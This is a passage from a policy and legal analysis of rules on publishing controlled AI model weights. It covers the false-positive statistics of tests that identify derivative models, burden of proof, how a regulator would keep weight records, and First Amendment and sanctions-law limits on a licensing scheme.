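A test with a low false-positive rate can still flag mostly unrelated models if few of the models screened are derivatives. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 unrelated models and ten derivatives with a test that has a 1% false-positive rate. The test will wrongly flag about 100 of the unrelated models. Even if it also finds all ten derivatives, about 91% of the flagged models will be unrelated.

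At a 1% false positive rate, screening all three million models on Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 30,000, and the regulator would have to repeat the search for every controlled model. That rate is tolerable only if the sole consequence of a flag is a second test.

A perfect result on a small benchmark doesn't show that false positives are rare enough for a large search. If a test makes no errors on 107 unrelated pairs of models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8% at 95% confidence, even if every pair is an independent trial. At that rate, a search of 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 280. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), one of the newest studies, uses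 90 unrelated pairs.

Tests with exact p-values are better suited to a large search, because the regulator can choose the false-positive rate. At a rate of one in ten million, a search of three million unrelated models would produce 0.3 false flags on average. The regulator should then confirm any match with a different method that can rule out a common ancestor, because a second test that also mistakes a common ancestor for a parent wouldn't confirm the match.

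### Who has to prove what

The regulator should have to prove that a file came from a controlled model. If publishers had to prove the opposite, a student who trained an original model but kept no records of the training could lose the case.

The amount of proof should depend on the penalty. A very small p-value, confirmed by another method, could justify a short takedown while the regulator investigates. A fine should require proof that the file more likely than not descends from the controlled model. A criminal conviction should require proof beyond reasonable doubt, including that the person knew what the file was.

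Once the regulator has a strong match, it can reasonably ask the publisher to explain it. A company that trained its own model can produce early checkpoints, data records and bills for computing time. If the checkpoints go back to the random starting weights and show no link to the controlled model, they are strong evidence of innocence. Failure to produce any records should count against a large developer, but much less against a hobbyist.

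Reordered units may suggest that somebody knew a model's origin and was hiding it, but they don't prove this on their own. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a common file converter automatically reorders some weights in Llama-type models.

### Does the regulator need a copy of the weights?

To compare a published file with a controlled model, a regulator needs some record of that model. If the regulator held a full copy of every controlled model, its servers would be an attractive target for thieves. Leaving all testing to Larkfield would be no better, because it might accuse a rival unfairly or overlook its own unlawful release.

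A small sample of the weights is enough for screening. A modelDNA record takes up about 1.5 megabytes, far too little to rebuild a model. Larkfield could deposit one when its model becomes controlled, while the regulator watches to make sure the record comes from the right files. The regulator should keep the record private, since someone who knew which weights it sampled could alter those weights.

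Some stronger tests require running both models. The regulator could run them by bringing the suspect file to Larkfield, or by using a sealed machine that reports only the result. An output test also requires access to the controlled model. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it needs the controlled model's scores for each possible next token, which a public API may not provide. The mandate should therefore require developers to keep every controlled version and make it available for testing, because a regulator can't check a leaked file against a model that its developer has deleted.

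## Does free speech law limit what the definition may cover?

If a regulator in the United States tries to make a publisher take down a file it has traced to a controlled model, the publisher can argue that posting the file was speech. The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to the states as well as to Congress. A court that accepted this argument could strike down a mandate whose definitions were otherwise sound.

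A mandate is especially open to a free speech challenge if an official decides before publication whether to allow it, as several of the 2026 bills propose. Lawyers call a rule that stops speech in advance a prior restraint, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint suppresses particular information, and the government has to show that publication would be a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, which courts accept more readily. Mark and Scher would treat a licence to release a model as an administrative restraint and a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic one.

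A court also has to decide how closely to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets speech for its content, the government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". Courts rarely uphold laws under this test, according to an explainer in Lawfare, an online legal publication. Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that restrict speech as a side effect of pursuing another aim. The government must show that this aim is important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and that the restriction doesn't go much further than the aim requires. If publishing weights isn't speech, the government needs only a rational reason for the ban.

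### Three cases about source code

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the paper describing it. A district court ruled that both were speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* binds no court, although many have cited it.

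*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned export rules on encryption source code, which a professor wanted to post on a website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court said the rules should face intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

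In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, in both source and object code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that code can be speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. It presumed the same of object code. It still upheld the law against distributing the program, because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not to any idea it conveyed.

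*Bernstein* and *Junger* would help Larkfield publish the code that defines its model's architecture. They would help much less with publishing the weights, because programmers don't use lists of a trillion numbers to explain things to each other. Weights are closer to object code, on which the cases are less settled. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is speech, because it had no evidence about how people used object code to communicate, though Mark and Scher read the decision as holding that it isn't.

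Both sides could cite *Corley*. A publisher could argue that weights are speech because researchers study them with special tools, as a few programmers study object code. The regulator could answer that the court upheld the ban on the DVD program even though it treated the program as speech. *Corley* is the most useful of the three cases for a drafter because it suggests that a ban aimed at what a file makes a computer do can stand whether or not the file is speech.

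### What the firearm-file case decided

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey acted against the company after it settled its dispute with the federal government. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to distribute, to anyone there without a manufacturer's licence, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued.

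On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Courts have to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had treated as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

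The court never decided whether the gun files were speech. The complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files did or expressed, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to amend it. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, therefore overstates the ruling by reporting that the court held pure code to be unprotected.

The plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The Court's public docket (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

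Larkfield would probably lose under the Third Circuit's test if it posted its full model for people to run. But the test depends on context, so a researcher who posted part of the same model to support a published finding might fare better. A mandate could therefore be valid against most publishers but invalid against a few.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Even a skilled engineer can't understand them by reading them. Rozenshtein uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to answer publishers who might say that sharing the weights is the best way to explain the model. Handing somebody a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

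Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If people can't use a model without its weights, a ban might violate the users' rights, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game by calling it object code. The First Amendment would also apply if somebody posted weights to protest AI regulation, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that no human writes the weights. They defend California's SB 1047 on the ground that it restricted weights because of what the weights do. They also describe versions of the bill that would fail a First Amendment challenge, such as one in which officials rejected every safety certification without reading it, or set a standard they intended nobody to meet.

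The opposing argument is that a language model's weights encode speech. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, points out that people choose the training text, and that the Supreme Court protects editorial choices about other people's words. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. People can't read weights directly, but they can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and the photograph is still expression. Paradis limits the argument to language models and would treat a model of protein folding like other scientific data.

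Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis takes the opposite view and would give the weights the full protection of speech but the algorithms, as instructions, only intermediate scrutiny.

The photograph comparison is a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in raw form. It is a weaker answer to the point about function, because decoding a photograph gives back the picture somebody took, while running a model produces answers that nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than ordinary compression does. Rozenshtein's side seems to have the better argument about general-purpose models published for people to run, but that argument is less secure for a model trained to express a particular outlook.

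A separate argument concerns the model's answers. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases protection on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. Salib denies that a model's answers are anyone's protected speech, but accepts that tools for speaking and listening get some weaker protection. On either view, a ban on releasing weights is easier to defend if it still allows API access, because people can still put questions to the model. But API access doesn't help a researcher who needs the weights themselves, or a hospital that can't send its data out.

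The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on model weights. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Court's recent decisions leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Fair procedures would take some of the regulator's time and staff, but they are worth including because a court could strike down a scheme without them in the first lawsuit, and the developer could then publish the weights before Congress passed a replacement.

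The standard list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for censoring films. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to stop the film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. These rules are needed because delay can suppress speech as effectively as a refusal, and because a censor, whose job is to censor, will tend to see danger where a judge might not. Later cases also require definite standards, so that an official can't refuse a licence out of dislike for the applicant or the message.

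The *Bernstein* panel applied these requirements to encryption licences. It objected that officials could delay indefinitely, had no clear criteria and faced no meaningful review in court.

Suppose Larkfield applies to publish a heavily pruned translation model. The regulator could have 60 days to approve the application or ask a court to block publication. The court would have its own fixed deadline, and the weights would stay private while it decided. *Freedman* permits a brief hold like this. If the regulator did neither, Larkfield could publish. That is a harsh result of a missed deadline, because nobody can recall published weights, but a wait with no time limit would be the easiest part of the scheme to challenge in court. The regulator should also be allowed to ask for missing information only once, because otherwise it could restart the 60 days whenever it liked.

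The burden of proof is harder to settle. If developers have to show that their altered copies are safe, any doubt counts against publication, whereas under *Freedman* the government would bear the burden. A workable compromise would require Larkfield to supply the file and its test results, and the regulator to prove in court that the model reaches the dangerous level.

Congress may not have to provide all the procedures that *Freedman* requires. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme that doesn't depend on the content of speech needs only adequate standards and effective court review. Whether these lighter rules apply would depend largely on how the mandate defines a controlled model.

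Clear standards matter even when a model is only hosted. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called for criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a problem must be. It proposed publishing the criteria first and writing them into statute later.

### Wording that is easier to defend

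A definition based on what a file can do is safer than one based on its message. The plaintiffs in the gun case argued that "may be used" was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed because the statute depended on whether the file could program a printer to make a gun, not on anyone's skill. Juries often decide such technical questions. By the same reasoning, "numbers that can run as a model" should be clear enough.

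The reconstruction test for fragments is more vulnerable to this objection, but the list of permitted files, along with quick rulings on any others, would resolve much of it.

A mandate should avoid defining controlled models by topic or opinion. Salib and colleagues agree that a court would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. A ban on publishing models that "spread misinformation" would have a similar problem, because officials would have to judge the content of the models' outputs.

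A capability test is better, but it isn't perfectly neutral. If the law controls a model because it can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a publisher will say that the law singles out a subject. The regulator can reply that the law concerns the practical help a user gets, whatever view the model expresses. The drafter can strengthen that reply by writing a test that measures whether users complete a dangerous task, rather than whether the model mentions it.

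A threshold based on the number of training operations does not depend on what a model's answers are about. Paradis still objects to laws that target a model's size, and compares them to laws on the resolution of an image. Under either level of scrutiny, the government would also have to justify using a threshold that tracks the danger poorly, so a capability-based exemption would help the law in court as well as in practice.

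A judge would also ask why the government needs to ban publishing a model weaker than one anybody can already download, so dropping the parity exclusion entirely would make the law harder to defend in court. Instead of excluding such models automatically, the law could let a regulator consider, case by case, whether publishing one would add to the danger.

The definition should cover fragments and research materials only narrowly. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research and to presume that a scheme for classifying it is unconstitutional. A mandate that covered training recipes or papers would therefore face the harder test. If the law banned releasing "any part" of the weights, a scientist who wanted to print one layer to illustrate a finding would be well placed to challenge it. Courts can strike down a whole law if it forbids too much protected speech compared with what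 it may properly forbid, so a phrase that broad could also put the ban on releasing complete models at risk.

### Informational materials and the choice of legal authority

A president might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, to restrict weights without waiting for Congress. The act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using those powers to regulate imports or exports of "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. Federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

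No court has decided whether weights are informational materials. Legion argued that they are in its suit over the June order, but the suit ended before a ruling. A publisher could point to the amendment's broad wording on formats, and the government could say that weights are a working part of a machine. Harvard Law Review describes the sanctions exemption as one for materials that already exist. That description fits a finished weight file better than an API, which generates answers on request. The amendment also has an exception for some materials under export control on nonproliferation or counterterrorism grounds, which might let the government restrict certain models.

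The export control statute has no such amendment. The Export Administration Regulations themselves exclude published material, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can narrow that exclusion, as it did for gun files. The statute also exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. People can still bring constitutional claims, but a licensing scheme for weights would start without the prompt court review that *Freedman* requires.

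A new act of Congress could supply that review, set deadlines and state that the Berman Amendment doesn't apply to controlled weights. Mark and Scher think agencies would need new legislation for an approval scheme in any case. The First Amendment would still limit the new act.
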